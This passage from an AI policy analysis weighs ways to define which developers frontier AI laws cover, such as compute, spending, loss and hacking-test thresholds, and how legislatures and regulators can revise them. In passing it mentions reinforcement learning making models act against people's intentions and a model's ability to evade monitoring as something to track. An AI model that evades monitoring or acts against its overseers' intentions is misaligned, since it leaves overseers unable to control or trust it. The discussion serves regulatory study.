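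Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A loss threshold would therefore have missed most of the progress OpenAI made when it introduced reasoning models. Mowshowitz still thinks loss is worth tracking alongside other measures.

Kaplan also expects developers to respond to a loss limit in unhelpful ways. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he thinks they could, at almost no cost, change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Or they could put more work into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit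 would cause the kind of reactivity that research on law school rankings describes, and might make models less safe.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If the first divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 200, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to oppose a simple common limit, although its scores are still good evidence that loss misses a lot.

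Measuring loss per word would solve the token problem, but a regulator would also need a shared test text, because OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code and Anthropic on its own data. Developers would have to keep the shared text out of their training data.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside companies and check the figures. These measures would give a much fuller picture, but they would be harder to turn into a single threshold that a developer could apply before training.

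### Baseline duties for every developer

In November 2026, California officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. The recommendations would need legislation to take effect.

A duty that applies to everyone has no threshold to go out of date and gives companies no reason to stay small. It would cover Developer D and perhaps the Arc Institute, if the law counted a research organisation as an AI company. Some duties, such as incident reporting, hardly need a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that reporting costs a company money only when an incident occurs, so a small developer whose models never cause one would have very little to do.

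Independent testing is different because every company covered would have to pay for it. At $100,000 per company, testing 5,000 companies would cost $500 million a year, much of it spent on harmless models. Small companies might close, or ignore the rule and hope nobody noticed. The state is creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, which could increase the supply of testers, but companies would still have to pay for testing.

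Baseline duties can therefore replace a category only where they cost developers little to comply with. A law with expensive duties still needs a test for who owes them. But if every developer had to report serious incidents, a mistake in that test would do less harm, because the state would still hear about incidents at companies the test had left out.

### The four developers again

The table applies these tests to the four invented developers. It assumes that the largest training run took 10^27 operations and adds some details:

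- Developer A spends $10 billion a year on AI research, B $4 billion, C $300 million and D $400 million.
- Measured in the same way, their losses are 0.68, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.95.
- A, B and D have models that pass a difficult hacking test, while C's model fails it.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
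| Both $1 billion on research and 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Either $1 billion on research or 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Pretraining loss of 0.70 or below | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Passes the hacking test | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
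| Baseline duties for every developer | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations misses B, whose model used fewer, but the spending and loss tests cover B because it is rich and uses efficient methods. C used more compute than B to build a worse model, so a compute threshold covers it and the loss and hacking tests don't.

Only the hacking test and the baseline duties cover D. But someone has to run the hacking test. If the law required it only for developers above 10^26 operations or $1 billion in research spending, nobody would have to test D's model. The state might then first learn about the model from an incident report, after the model had broken into someone's systems.

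### Who can change the test?

*Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer and colleagues of how California should carry out SB 53, warns that governments that respond to AI too early may entrench ineffective policies. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The table compares five ways to revise or end a category of covered companies.

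| Method | Who can block a change | How fast it acts | Cost to predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual advice to the legislature (California) | Either house of the legislature, or the governor | Usually a year or more | Low, because developers can follow the bill |
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission by doing nothing; Parliament or the Council by objecting | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | Moderate |
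| Periodic review of each designation | The officials who decide; a court if the company sues | Up to a year between reviews | High for the companies under review |
| Automatic indexing | Nobody, without a new law | On a fixed schedule | Low if the index is public and stable |
| Expiry date | Anyone who can block renewal | On the date in the law | High as the date approaches |

California's procedure is a compromise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators adopted it to address opponents' concerns, replacing a plan that let the Attorney General adjust the law's coverage by regulation. It was reasonable to object to that plan because the Attorney General also enforces the law and would have chosen which companies to cover before suing them. SB 1047 would have avoided this by giving the power to a separate Board of Frontier Models.

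The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It can recommend changing the compute threshold or replacing compute with another measure. It must consider whether developers can apply a test early and easily and whether outsiders can verify the result, much as the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised. But the law requires the department to keep the definitions focused on models and developers at the frontier. A dangerous model well behind the frontier, such as D's, might remain outside those definitions even if the department did its job perfectly.

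Public comments to the department were due by 1 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic revealed how little compute most of its recent models had used. The department must still assess recent evidence, so it can consider both disclosures without relying on public comments.

A recommendation takes effect only after both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a given capability would by then need a sixth of the compute it needed when the department made its recommendation. An urgency bill can take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

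The European Commission can change its compute threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the AI Act empowers it to write. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. At the same sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about a third in three months. South Korea's government can act by decree, which may be faster.

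A quick procedure doesn't help if officials never start it. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since 2024, and the threshold is still 10^25. One remedy would be to require the Commission to publish a yearly decision to keep or change the number, with its reasons. The Center for Data Innovation suggests that Congress tell CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry. CAISI has the technical knowledge to do this, but the companies it consulted would include those with the most to gain from a narrow definition.

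Developers need some warning of a change, particularly if they have already paid for a training run. A regulator could give a year's notice, but the new number would be a year old when it took effect. Alternatively, it could apply the new number at once, but only to training runs that hadn't started. This would protect existing plans without the delay, though it would leave older models under the old rule.

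### Reviews, indexes and expiry dates

Periodic reviews examine one company at a time. The yearly reviews in American financial law gave each designated company a regular chance to leave the list. Such reviews can remove companies that don't belong on the list, but they don't cover companies that were never on it. They also take a lot of work. If one review took four officials a month, reviewing the 33 models that Epoch counted above 10^25 operations would take 11 years of staff time, and reviewing the 165 forecast for the end of 2028 would take 55.

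Automatic indexing needs no such decisions. A $500 million revenue threshold tied to inflation of 3 per cent a year would rise to about $580 million after five years, and any company could calculate it. Compute has no equally reliable index. To keep covering models of the same capability, a legislature could divide the threshold each year by the annual gain in training efficiency. Starting from 10^26, two years at a sixfold annual gain would lower the threshold to about 2.8 × 10^24. At a threefold gain it would be 1.1 × 10^25, about four times higher. Researchers can't yet say which rate is right, and the error from using the wrong one would grow every year. An index also keeps the same metric, so annual changes to the threshold could make the law look current even after compute had stopped being a useful measure.

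An expiry date forces a decision by ending the category unless the legislature renews it. This puts the burden of winning a vote on the category's supporters instead of its critics, but it also lets opponents end the category by delaying. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If a frontier AI law expired in the same way, developers might have no safety duties the next day, even if their models had become more dangerous.

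An expiry date that applied only to the compute threshold would avoid this. The developers' duties would continue, and if the legislature hadn't agreed on a replacement threshold by that date, the Department of Technology's latest recommendation would take effect. Opponents of the change would then have to win a vote to stop it, because delay would no longer preserve the old threshold.
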